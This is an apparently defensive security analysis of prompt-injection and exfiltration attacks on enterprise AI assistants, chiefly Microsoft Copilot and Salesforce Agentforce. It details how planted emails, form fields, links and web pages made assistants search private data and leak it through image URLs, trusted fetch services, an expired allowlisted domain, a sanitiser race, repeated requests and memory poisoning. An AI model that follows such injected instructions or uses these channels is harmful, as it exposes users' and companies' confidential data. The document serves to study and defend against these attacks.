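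Ravia doesn't date the two fetch services, but they probably predate Copilot, since embedding material in a site and previewing content are useful without an assistant. Without Copilot, an attacker could still have made Teams fetch an address, but would have had to write that address and couldn't have put anything secret in it. The service became a way to steal data once Copilot could write addresses containing information the employee was allowed to read.

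Microsoft's official description of the flaw, given in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), attributes it to command injection in Copilot and doesn't mention Teams. The changes that Reddy and Gujral report also concern Copilot, which now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These measures would protect Copilot even if the Teams service stayed the same, but they wouldn't protect another assistant whose page accepts images from Teams.

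Reddy and Gujral suggest a way to make such a service safer without removing it. The vendor's software would sign each address it wants the server to fetch, using a signature that expires after a short time. An attacker could still have the model write an address, but the server would refuse to fetch it without a valid signature. This works only if the vendor doesn't automatically sign every address in the model's answers.

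Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Aim Security's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was a long time for such a repair, and that it had taken a while to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. An attack that crosses several products may not obviously belong to any one team. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

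### Whether "LLM scope violation" explains more

Ravia calls the central problem in EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", which means that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. A simpler explanation is that the attackers combined a prompt injection with an open proxy, a server that fetches any address for anyone.

The new term does describe a distinct group of injections. Permiso's email made Copilot add a fake security alert to a summary without using any of the employee's other data, whereas EchoLeak's email made the model take information from sources outside the message. A defender could try to block that step even if they cannot recognise every malicious instruction.

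Ravia's precedent for a specific defence is the stack canary, which protects programs against stack overflows. In a stack overflow, an attacker writes past the end of a memory area and changes data that controls what the program does next. The canary is a value that the program places in memory and checks later. If the value has changed, the program stops.

The comparison only partly holds, because software can check a canary against a known correct value but has no such value for a user's consent. If a supplier writes "please compare this quote with our last contract", the request comes from outside and involves internal data, and the employee may want the model to follow it. The definition allows for this by mentioning consent, but software must then work out what the employee consented to, which is much the same problem the classifiers already have.

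The term is also easy to misread. Goldman explains it as tricking a model into accessing or exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle. In EchoLeak, though, Copilot was allowed to read all the data involved, and the violation was using it for a stranger.

Reddy and Gujral's theoretical comparison of defences gives some support to the simpler explanation. They expect that separating outside text from internal text would address the scope violation but would not reliably prevent a zero-click theft, whereas a strict CSP or a list of permitted addresses would. They also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This is hard to reconcile with their comparison, but it seems right, since an email outside the context can't instruct the model. The drawback is that Copilot would also ignore a new customer's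 email about the project.

The simpler explanation accounts for every step of the theft and highlights the Teams server, which the term "LLM scope violation" leaves out. Ravia's idea is more useful as a design rule that a stranger's message should not determine how an assistant uses internal data.

### An expired domain at Salesforce

In Goldman's article on EchoLeak, Gruss named Salesforce's Agentforce as a platform that might have similar weaknesses. About seven weeks later, on 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported such a weakness to Salesforce and called it ForcedLeak.

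Salesforce makes customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store customer details and sales records. Its Agentforce product lets them build AI agents that use those records. Like a productivity suite, a CRM system accepts text from strangers. Many companies have a Web-to-Lead form on their website, where visitors can leave contact details and describe what they need. Salesforce stores each entry as a lead, or potential customer. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the description field could hold 42,000 characters, which left plenty of room for instructions.

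According to The Hacker News (2025), when an employee asked the agent to process such a lead, it followed the instructions in the description as well as the employee's request. It searched the CRM for information about leads and put the results in an image's address. Noma's demonstration took the leads' email addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists sales pipeline details and internal communications as also at risk.

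Salesforce also had a CSP to block images from unknown domains. But its list of allowed domains included a Salesforce-related one whose registration had expired, so anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Willison (2025) explains that the researchers registered the domain and received the leads' data in their server logs. In a statement quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben, Noma called this "a trusted exfiltration channel".

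In EchoLeak, the researchers had to find a Microsoft server that would forward the data. In ForcedLeak, the browser sent the data straight to them because they now owned a domain on the list. This step required no programming error, and Salesforce could have prevented it by renewing the domain's registration or deleting it from the list. The lapse alone was probably of little use to an attacker, who also needed a way to put an image from that domain on a Salesforce page. Agentforce let anyone who filled in a form do this.

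Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a subset of the techniques in EchoLeak. That is fair for the injection and the image, but the lists of trusted domains failed for different reasons. A vendor that responded to EchoLeak by checking its servers for fetch services could have missed an expired domain on its list.

Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its CSP. From 8 September 2025 it also enforced a separate list, Trusted URLs, which limits the addresses its agents can call or include in their output, whether as clickable links or images. But this is another list of approved domains, and customers have to maintain part of it. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators must add every outside domain their agents need or risk disrupting the agents.

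The security company PromptArmor advises administrators to block images from a listed domain unless they need them, and to avoid wildcards for sites that host user content. A wildcard for a file-sharing service, for example, may cover all its customers' pages, much as Copilot's list covered every organisation's SharePoint site.

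## Ordinary web and application bugs that the assistant makes exploitable

On 10 March 2026 Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-26144, an Excel bug of a type that web developers have dealt with for more than twenty years. Such bugs are common and often minor, but Microsoft rated this one critical and warned that an attacker might use it to make Copilot send out a user's data.

### A scripting flaw in Excel

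The flaw is a case of cross-site scripting (XSS). The usual definition, repeated in stack.watch's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is that a program puts text that a user controls into a web page without first making it harmless. Suppose a shop's website displays customers' reviews exactly as typed. If a review contains program code, the browser of everyone who opens the page runs it, because the browser can't distinguish it from the shop's own code. The customer's code can then do whatever the shop's code can do on that page, such as read a visitor's order history.

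Programmers prevent this by escaping the text, which means replacing the characters that mark the start of code with equivalents that look the same on screen but that the browser doesn't treat as code. Like parameterised queries for databases, escaping works reliably if programmers do it everywhere, and many XSS bugs occur because somebody forgot to do it in one place.

Office programs such as Excel use web technology for parts of what they display, but Microsoft has not said which part was at fault. Copilot's Agent mode carries out multi-step tasks in a workbook instead of only answering questions about it. Microsoft (2026) warns in its advisory that an attacker who exploits the bug could potentially make Agent mode send data out through "unintended network egress", and describes this as a zero-click attack.

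That warning is nearly everything Microsoft has published about how the attack would work. It leaves unclear whether the script would instruct Copilot, whether Copilot would trigger the script by processing the workbook, and which data could leak. Microsoft credits an anonymous finder, so there is no detailed account like the one Ravia gave of EchoLeak. Microsoft considered exploitation unlikely and knew of no cases.

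Other writers have filled the gaps with guesses. For example, the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) that Copilot could trigger a hidden script through a preview pane, although Microsoft states in the advisory that the Preview Pane is not a way to exploit the flaw.

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that rewards researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, was more careful. TrendAI ZDI's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) calls the flaw a "simple" XSS bug that becomes a zero-click leak through Copilot, and the reviewer expects more attacks of this kind. The reviewer also infers that an attacker could reach only what the signed-in user can, but notes that Microsoft hasn't said so. The same review calls 33 bugs that Adobe had fixed in one of its products that month "not too exciting" because they were simple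 XSS bugs.

The severity scores differ in a similar way. In the public record of the flaw, Microsoft (2026) scores it 7.5 out of 10, assuming that the user does nothing and the attacker obtains a lot of confidential data. The US National Vulnerability Database scores it 4.7, assuming that the user has to act and the leak is limited. The database entry doesn't include reasons, but 4.7 would suit an ordinary XSS bug, whereas Microsoft's score fits the attack through Copilot.

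If Microsoft's warning is right, this is an inherited vulnerability that the assistant makes worse. The bug was in Excel, and customers had to install an Excel update to remove it. Switching off Agent mode would have prevented the theft that Microsoft describes but left the bug in place.

### How SearchLeak worked

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is much better documented, because Varonis published a full account on 15 June 2026. The attack targeted Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The victim had to click one link.

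Web addresses often include parameters, pieces of information near the end that tell a page what to show. Search engines have long put the user's search words in a parameter so that people can bookmark or share a search, and Copilot's search page did the same. On an older search engine, an attacker who chose the words could do little more than show the victim odd results. But Copilot passed the words to a language model, which followed them as instructions. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection.

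An attacker could therefore write a link that told Copilot to find an email, copy its title and put the title into the address of an image. The employee was already signed in, so the attacker needed no password. The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so an employee who checked the domain before clicking, as security training recommends, would have found nothing wrong. According to Varonis, the usual link filters would not have blocked it either.

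Text in a link is in one respect harder to defend against than a planted email or calendar invitation. The assistant retrieves an email as outside content, so the vendor can at least try to mark it as less trustworthy than the user's request. The text in a link replaces the user's request, so even a model that had learned to obey only the user would obey the attacker.

Copilot's answer now contained an image written in HTML, the language of web pages. Microsoft's sanitiser, a program that makes output safe to display, wrapped the answer in a code block so that the browser would show the HTML as plain text instead of loading the image.

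The sanitiser ran too late to stop the browser from requesting the image. A language model produces its answer a few words at a time, and Copilot's page displayed each piece as it arrived, but the sanitiser started only once the answer was complete. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

Varonis advises vendors to sanitise text as they display it. For HTML, a program can do this without delaying the answer by escaping each character as it arrives. Other checks are harder to do piece by piece. To decide whether a web address is suspicious, for instance, the page would have to hold the address back until the model had finished writing it. A check on the finished page would probably have caught EchoLeak's footnote-style links, but it would have come too late for SearchLeak.

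The attacker still couldn't load the image from their own server, because the page's CSP would have blocked it. But the CSP allowed Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from outside addresses. The image URL in Copilot's answer pointed to this feature and included a second address on the attacker's server, which contained the email's title. When Bing fetched that address, the title appeared in the attacker's log.

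The title in Varonis' example contained a security code. Many services email such codes to confirm a sign-in or reset a password. The Hacker News points out that they often stay valid for a few minutes, long enough for an attacker's script to use one. Varonis says the text of emails, meeting notes and salary files was also at risk because Copilot could search all of them, though the instructions Varonis published take only a title. The employee might have noticed Copilot working on something they hadn't asked for, but the title would already have been stolen.

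### Removing one step at a time

Varonis argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Removing each in turn supports this claim and suggests what an attacker could have tried instead.

If Copilot had treated the text in the link only as search words, or had put it in the search box and waited for the employee to press Enter, a single click would not have let the attacker influence the answer. Copilot would not have written the image, so the attacker could not have exploited the late sanitiser or Bing's image search without another way to give Copilot instructions, such as an email that the search retrieved. EchoLeak began with such an email, although Varonis doesn't report trying this on Enterprise Search.

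If the sanitiser had run in time, the link would still have made Copilot search the mailbox and write the title into the image's address. But the employee would have seen only a line of code, and no data would have left because the browser would have requested nothing. An attacker could have tried an ordinary link instead of the image, but if Copilot had displayed it, the employee would have had to click a second time.

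Third, if Bing had not been on the CSP's list, the browser would have found the image while the answer was still arriving but refused to load it. If Bing had stayed on the list but did not fetch addresses supplied by strangers, the title would have reached Microsoft's server and gone no further. The attacker would have had to find another approved service that fetches outside addresses. This was realistic, since Aim Labs had found two, in SharePoint and Teams, a year earlier.

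SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. But an attacker might be able to replace the fixed weakness with another of the same kind and reuse the other two.

Microsoft has not said which of them it repaired. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record from 4 June, describes the flaw as command injection in Copilot and mentions neither the sanitiser nor Bing. By then Microsoft had fixed the problem on its own servers and knew of no exploitation.

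Customers could not have fixed any of the three flaws themselves. The Hacker News suggests that administrators look for Copilot search links containing HTML or encoded text, and for unusual requests to Bing's image search. The Bing requests would be easy to miss because employees use Bing for ordinary reasons and, as in EchoLeak, the company would not see the connection to the attacker.

### How much the assistant contributed

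Varonis concludes from SearchLeak that AI creates new paths to "old, familiar bugs that were previously unexploitable". This is partly right, but Varonis conflates old bugs with old types of bugs.

The claim fits Bing best. Like the Teams service in EchoLeak, Bing's image search became a way to steal data once Copilot could write private text into the address. An attacker could in principle have used the same route without a language model, through another page that displayed private data, accepted images from Bing and let the attacker insert HTML. Varonis doesn't describe such a page, but developers had reason to be wary of Bing's image search before Copilot.

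Copilot did not inherit the late sanitiser bug. Programmers have made timing mistakes for decades, but this one was in the software that displays Copilot's answers, so nobody could have exploited it before Copilot existed.

Varonis regards the link parameter as specific to AI, but it has a precedent in cross-site request forgery, where an attacker gets a signed-in person's browser to send a request the person never intended, such as one that changes the email address on their account. Web developers learned to require proof that such a request came from the site's own pages, and not to let a link change anything by itself. Search links seemed safe without these precautions because a search only reads data and shows it to someone entitled to see it. That assumption failed when the words in the link could also instruct the search engine what to do with the results.

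Only the Bing step, then, is strictly inherited. Varonis's claim that the AI component tied the weaknesses together is better supported. In response to a plain-English request, Copilot searched a mailbox, picked out a title and wrote it into a URL. On an older web page, an attacker would normally have had to run their own script in the employee's browser to do this, which an XSS bug makes possible. A CSP can block such a script, but Copilot did the same work without the attacker having to run one.

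### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis found the same entry point in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, and published two attacks on it. In all three cases, Microsoft had a safeguard, but the researchers found a gap in what it covered.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
| How the data left | Copilot opened the attacker's address | The browser loaded an image through Bing | Copilot opened the attacker's address |
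| Gap in the safeguard | The check on outgoing data covered only the first request | The sanitiser ran after the browser had displayed the answer | A second parameter removed the need to press Enter |
| Made public | January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |

Copilot Personal can open web pages itself, so the attack in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) needed no image and no help from Bing. The attacker's link told Copilot to put personal information into a web address and then open that address. Copilot usually opened a page only if given a good reason, so the researchers disguised the request as a puzzle. Copilot could also remove sensitive data from an address before opening it, but it did so only on the first attempt. In a test with a secret phrase, it left the phrase in on the second attempt, so the researchers told it to do everything twice. They suspect that Microsoft had limited the check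 for speed.

Once Copilot had opened the attacker's page, the page could give it further instructions, which could depend on what Copilot had already revealed. In Varonis' example, the attacker asked for the user's name and later for their location and a summary of their last conversation. The later requests did not appear in the link the user clicked, so a security team could not tell from the link what the attacker was trying to steal. The theft could continue after the user closed the Copilot tab.

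The Reprompt attack became public in mid-January 2026, though sources give different dates. According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis reported it to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft distributed the fix on 13 January 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, called it newly disclosed on 14 January, and Malwarebytes published *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) a day later. The 26 January date on Varonis' own article, Taler's *Reprompt* (2026), marks an update. A March date probably comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which republished the article on 30 March.

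Other assistants have also accepted prompts from links. Varonis credits Tenable with earlier research on this in ChatGPT and LayerX Security with similar work on Perplexity. Varonis has also reported a one-click attack, RovoBlast, on the assistant made by the software company Atlassian. The weakness isn't limited to Microsoft 365 because it comes from a convenience that several companies copied from ordinary search pages.

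In January, Varonis said that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers. SearchLeak later used the same entry point in Enterprise Search, where the researchers had expected stronger protection. A company would have been wrong to conclude from the January announcement that its own Copilot was safe.

In Reprompt, the prompt in a link ran as soon as the page loaded. By the time of Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the link only filled Copilot's input box, and the user had to press Enter to send the prompt. Varonis doesn't explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed the page after hearing about Reprompt. The researchers used an undocumented second parameter to make the prompt run automatically.

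The researchers had learned about this parameter from Copilot. They asked it how a link could run a prompt without the user's involvement, and when it replied that this was impossible, they kept asking why. In its answers, Copilot named the parameter and described the protections that supposedly disabled it, but the parameter worked when the researchers tried it. It looks like a leftover from an earlier version of the page, though the only evidence for this is Copilot's own explanation, and language models often get such things wrong.

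CoSnitch could reach more data than Reprompt if the user had connected Copilot to other services, such as Gmail, Google Drive or OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. The attacker's prompt then made Copilot send data out by putting it in a web address and opening that address, much as Copilot opens a page that a user asks it to summarize. Varonis stresses that Gmail was not at fault, because the user had given Copilot permission to read the mail. But a flaw in Microsoft's assistant could still expose mail that Google stored, so a company that audits only its own suite may overlook part of the risk.

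Varonis also showed that a web page with hidden instructions could write to Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. As with Gemini's Saved Info, the stored text would affect later conversations, and changing the password would not remove it. In one example, the researchers used this method to make Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless.

Varonis reported CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Microsoft credits the Varonis researcher, one of its own employees and a third person, Spandan Pokhrel, with finding the flaw. If they found it separately, an attacker could well have found it too during those eight months, but neither company reports any exploitation.

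TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* notes that Microsoft has not explained its fix and speculates that Copilot may now have instructions not to discuss its safeguards. Such an instruction alone would be a poor fix, because anyone who knew about the parameter could still use it.

### Open redirects in Copilot

Copilot is also an ordinary web application, with sign-in pages and links that can have bugs. On 2 July 2026 Microsoft published one of these bugs, an open redirect (CVE-2026-41106), and scored it 9.3 out of 10, higher than the Excel flaw, SearchLeak or CoSnitch.

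When someone follows a link to a document and has to sign in first, the site needs to remember where to send them afterwards, and it often keeps that destination in the link. If the site doesn't check the destination, an attacker can write a link that starts at the trusted site and redirects to a fake one. Attackers can use such links for phishing, but security teams usually treat the flaw as minor.

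A score of 9.3 implies a more serious flaw. Microsoft classified it as an elevation of privilege, which gives an attacker rights they did not have. It rated the potential harm to data confidentiality and integrity as high, and indicated that the damage could extend beyond the component with the bug. The attack did require some action by the victim, such as clicking a link.

An open redirect can do this much damage by leaking a sign-in token, which is a well-known attack. After a user signs in, many sign-in systems send the browser back to the application with a token, a temporary key that proves who the user is. If an open redirect then forwards the browser to the attacker's server with the token attached, the attacker can use it to act as that user. This would fit Microsoft's rating, but Microsoft has published no technical details and has not said whether the language model played any part.

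The July flaw followed another open redirect in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-33102, which Microsoft (2026) published in April 2026 with the same score. Microsoft employees found both, and Henrique Pereira was among those credited each time. The April repair may have missed the July case, or employees may have looked for similar mistakes after finding the first. Writing about an unrelated pair of Windows bugs in March, TrendAI ZDI recommended making fixes "as broad as possible" to avoid missing related cases.

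Both redirects were in Copilot itself, so they are not strictly inherited flaws, but the suite may explain why they mattered so much. An open redirect on a site with no private data is useful mainly for phishing, whereas an employee signed in to Copilot can reach their mail, meetings and files from one place.

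## Permissions and labels the assistant takes over from the suite

The data an employee can reach through Copilot depends on SharePoint permissions, which people often set years before the company bought the assistant. Mistakes in those permissions can expose data even without an attacker.

Copilot's main safeguard is security trimming, which excludes anything the employee can't open from the assistant's searches. Microsoft says it relies on the same access controls as the rest of the suite. A company doesn't have to write separate rules for the assistant, and if it removes somebody from a project's site, Copilot should stop using the project's files to answer that person. This is much safer than letting the model read everything and instructing it to withhold confidential material, because a prompt injection could override that instruction.

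But Copilot also inherits every mistake in the permissions. In its deployment advice, Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face with Copilot. It lists mundane causes, such as sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match those of their site. People also upload files without checking who else can open the site.

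Other vendors' assistants can read the same files through connectors. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds in a comparison with ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, though it has an obvious interest in the result. Some connectors request a file when the user asks a question, so Microsoft checks the user's permission each time. Others copy files into the vendor's index. If someone later tightens the permissions on the original, the copy may stay available under the old permissions until the next synchronisation.

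### A salary file that nobody had found

Suppose an HR manager saves the results of a salary review as a Word document on a SharePoint site. The site once held training material, so its permissions include a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", but the manager doesn't notice. Nobody outside HR knows the site exists, and nobody else opens the document for eight months.

SharePoint indexes new documents on shared sites daily, so Copilot can find this one almost from the start. An engineer preparing for an appraisal asks Copilot, "What do senior engineers here usually earn?" The search matches the meaning of the question to a passage in the document. The permission check passes because the engineer belongs to the group. Copilot answers with colleagues' salaries and links to the file.

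Every part of the system worked as designed. The engineer could have found the document with SharePoint's ordinary search, but only by deliberately looking for it, whereas Copilot found it in response to a reasonable question about the engineer's own pay.

The result would have been different if the manager had shared the document through a "People in your organization" link, which sounds like the same thing. According to Microsoft's guide to sharing links, a file shared this way doesn't appear in a person's search results or in Copilot until that person redeems the link, normally by opening it. In an online question-and-answer session hosted by Microsoft (2025), an employee confirmed that Copilot returns content shared with the "Everyone except external users" group unless an administrator has restricted it, but returns link-shared content only after the user has clicked the link.

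A small experiment in Office 365 IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) showed the same behaviour. The author created a document about a fictional camera, the Bunsen BX7, and shared it through a company-wide link. When asked about the camera from a second account, Copilot replied with general text about digital cameras. After the second account opened the link, Copilot answered from the document and cited it.

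However, according to Microsoft's guide, a link sent in an Outlook email, in a Teams chat or from SharePoint's sharing window is redeemed automatically for up to 100 individual recipients. An employee who ignored the HR manager's email could therefore still come across the salaries in Copilot. Automatic redemption doesn't work for groups or for posts in Teams channels.

An administrator who counts company-wide links therefore tends to overestimate what Copilot can reach. A single site open to the built-in group can matter more, because it may expose all its files to every employee.

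### Whether being hard to find was a protection

Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to see. In its guidance for SharePoint administrators, it adds that users "might see" Copilot as exposing content that was in fact overshared. This is true of the salary file, which the engineer could have opened at any time in those eight months.

Critics reply that files were protected by being hard to find. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) starts from a fictional sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, a security company that sells software for monitoring agents, told John that companies built their permission systems on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious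 humans", whereas AI agents don't get tired or frustrated. He also says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to the wrong employees, but the article gives no details of these cases.

The experience of red teams, which companies hire to imitate attackers, gives the argument about friction some support independent of Zenity's cases. *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) explains that searching SharePoint by hand is slow and difficult without knowing the names of internal projects, and that unusual searches may alert the security team. Yet red teams at Barradell-Johns' company, Pen Test Partners, regularly find staff storing password lists and private keys there.

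Friction was therefore a weak defence against a determined intruder. It worked better against ordinary employees, few of whom would spend an evening clicking through old sites looking for something interesting. An assistant largely removes this protection against employees.

If the difficulty of finding files counts as protection, switching on Copilot changes who can in practice read a company's files, even though no permission has changed. In that case, it makes sense to correct the permissions first. Microsoft seems to accept this in practice, whatever it says about the principle, because its deployment plan has administrators look for overshared content in stages as they introduce Copilot.

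### How much companies overshare

Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for finding and fixing excessive permissions. The figures may still be accurate, but it is important to check what each one measures.

Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) has the clearest method. Varonis examined the data of 1,000 organisations directly rather than surveying them, and covered nearly 10 billion files and other cloud resources. CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security*, an article from the accountants' body in British Columbia, reports that in 90% of these organisations, sensitive files were open to all employees through Copilot, and that the average organisation had more than 25,000 exposed sensitive folders.

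A single misplaced file is presumably enough to put a company in the 90%, which makes the high share less surprising. A few very large companies could also raise the average number of folders considerably. Both figures measure what employees could have reached, whether or not anyone asked a question that would have found it.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) analysed data from a selection of the company's own customers for the first half of 2025 and found that Copilot had accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* adds that the average organisation had more than 3,000 user interactions with Copilot in that time.

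If the two figures cover the same activity, Copilot accessed close to a thousand sensitive records per interaction, far more than it could show in one answer. This is probably because one file can contain many records. If Copilot uses a customer list with 5,000 rows to look up one telephone number, that might count as 5,000 records accessed. The figure doesn't measure how many records employees saw, or how many of those they shouldn't have seen. Security Magazine nevertheless reported that Copilot and similar tools had "exposed" around three million records per organisation.

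Most of the figures from 2026 come from surveys, which depend on what respondents notice and are willing to admit. In one by ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, nearly one in three organisations reported that AI had exposed data. Manchester Times' *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* lists customer records as the most commonly exposed data, at 36%, with HR records at 30%. Only 51% of the organisations had completed a full governance review since enabling Microsoft's AI tools.

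CoreView, another vendor, found that 73% of top executives and vice presidents had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment, compared with 60% of managers. These figures measure worry about Copilot more than they measure oversharing. Microsoft's 2026 Data Security Index found that generative AI tools were involved in 32% of the surveyed organisations' data security incidents, but that figure isn't limited to Copilot or to files with the wrong permissions.

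Together, these sources are good evidence that excessive permissions are common, but none of them measures how often an assistant gives an employee information the company wanted to keep from them. A company deciding about Copilot would most want that figure.

### What a sensitivity label changes

Permissions control who can open a file. Many companies also use sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to control what people do with it afterwards. A label can be a simple marking, or it can encrypt the file and attach usage rights. The most important right for Copilot is EXTRACT, which lets a person copy text out of the file. According to Microsoft, if a user can view an encrypted file but lacks EXTRACT, Copilot won't summarise it but can still offer a link.

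A company can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules about how people and programs may handle sensitive content. A rule can bar Copilot from processing anything with a particular label. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns administrators not to rely on a label's name. A "Highly Confidential" label doesn't stop Copilot unless the label withholds the EXTRACT right or a DLP rule refers to it. Encryption alone isn't enough either, because Microsoft's default permission level for an encrypting label includes EXTRACT.

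Microsoft documents several situations in which labels have less effect than an administrator might expect:

- A label on a site or a Teams team doesn't pass to the items inside it, so Copilot can summarise messages from a "Confidential" team without showing that label.
- A label on a meeting invitation covers the body of the invitation but not its date, time or recipients.
- Copilot in the Edge browser can use an encrypted page in the active tab even if the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the company also uses DLP in Edge.
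- Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the other members.

Channel Agent is an exception to Microsoft's general position. If a manager asks it about a restricted file, it may post a summary that everyone in the channel can read, including people who can't open the file. Microsoft warns the person who asks that this can happen, and administrators can turn the agent off, but a DLP policy can't prevent it from summarising labelled files.

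Sensitive text can lose its protection when Copilot uses it in a new document. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since a release on 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates take the highest label in the data it used. In a demonstration with invented material about a company acquisition, a report was labeled "Highly Confidential" without Kusenberg using the label menu.

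That wouldn't help with the salary review if the HR manager had never labelled it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for Cowork, one of Microsoft's AI tools. It would keep a file or email out of Cowork's answers if the suite had already classified the content as sensitive, even if it has no label. Microsoft estimates the control will be available in January 2027.

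### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

Labels and DLP rules work only if the assistant applies them, and for at least part of January and February 2026 Copilot Chat did not. Customers first reported on 21 January that it was using emails labelled confidential despite a DLP policy meant to prevent this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reconstructs the events from Microsoft's service notices. On 3 February Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders did not appear to be affected.

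By 10 February Microsoft was distributing a fix. It later told Windows Report that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). Office 365 IT Pros tested the policy after the fix with an email about a fictional "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents, so it may reveal that a confidential message exists even when the policy works. Office 365 IT Pros also asked whether the error had always existed or came from a recent change, since Sent Items would seem an easy folder to test.

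Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Copilot had shown users emails that they had written themselves. According to GMX, the support site of the National Health Service (NHS) in England suggested that the fault had affected the NHS, but the NHS told BBC News that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed.

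This is a fair description of the direct harm, which seems to have been small. Microsoft's statement that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept. The policies were still in the settings, but Copilot wasn't following them. While the fault lasted, an attack like EchoLeak could have drawn on confidential messages that a customer believed it had excluded. Nobody has reported such an attack.

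The mail service had stored the emails and their labels correctly, so by Microsoft's account the bug was mainly in Copilot and not inherited from the suite. But it exposes a limitation of the suite's labels. A label that doesn't also encrypt the message protects the contents only from programs that check the label, so every new assistant has to check it too.

### SharePoint agents and the file that wouldn't open

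Pen Test Partners found a different failure while testing a client's security, and Barradell-Johns published the finding on 7 May 2025. It involved SharePoint agents, versions of Copilot that answer questions about particular sites. A company with Copilot licences gets a default agent on each site, and Barradell-Johns says many companies hadn't realised they had these agents.

The testers, using an employee's account, found a file with a name like "Passwords.txt" beside an encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information. The account had Restricted View permission, which normally lets a person read a file in the browser but not download it. In this case, SharePoint also blocked the file from opening in the browser. The testers then asked the site's agent for the file's contents, and it printed them, including the passwords needed for the spreadsheet.

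The agent's answer was consistent with Microsoft's rule because the account had permission to view the file. But the agent was the only way the employee could use that permission. It also made the ban on downloading ineffective, because anyone can copy text out of a Copilot chat.

Microsoft documents a similar gap in another SharePoint setting, which stops people from copying text out of files in a library. SharePoint applies that restriction when someone downloads a file, so it doesn't prevent Copilot from summarising the stored original. Something similar may have happened with Restricted View, but Barradell-Johns was still investigating how SharePoint had blocked the file.

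Reading the file through the agent also left fewer visible traces. In Pen Test Partners' test environment, the file's details showed no recent view after the agent read it, whereas opening a file directly left a record. An employee whose account has been taken over therefore has one less chance to notice the intrusion. Microsoft's monitoring tools let administrators see who used an agent and which files it accessed, but Pen Test Partners found that even mature organisations monitored little about their agents except cost.

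Office 365 IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) objected that the attacker first needs a compromised account, that a default agent can search only its own site, and that Copilot finds nothing the account can't already reach. Its follow-up eight days later, *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue* (2025), added that the client must have managed its permissions badly and left available controls unused. It also argued that employees uploading company files to ChatGPT were a more urgent problem.

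Most of this is reasonable, but a dishonest employee already has an account and doesn't need to compromise one. Better management of permissions would have made the incident less likely, but that doesn't explain why an agent could read a file that SharePoint wouldn't open.

The two sides also disagree about which file was blocked. Office 365 IT Pros says it was the encrypted spreadsheet and blames Excel's weak password protection. Barradell-Johns says it was the text file beside it, in which case Excel's protection doesn't explain the result. Office 365 IT Pros separately showed that Copilot could display passwords from a password-protected worksheet. Excel's worksheet protection is meant to prevent editing and doesn't encrypt the contents, but the finding is a useful warning for anyone who relies on a worksheet password to keep data secret.

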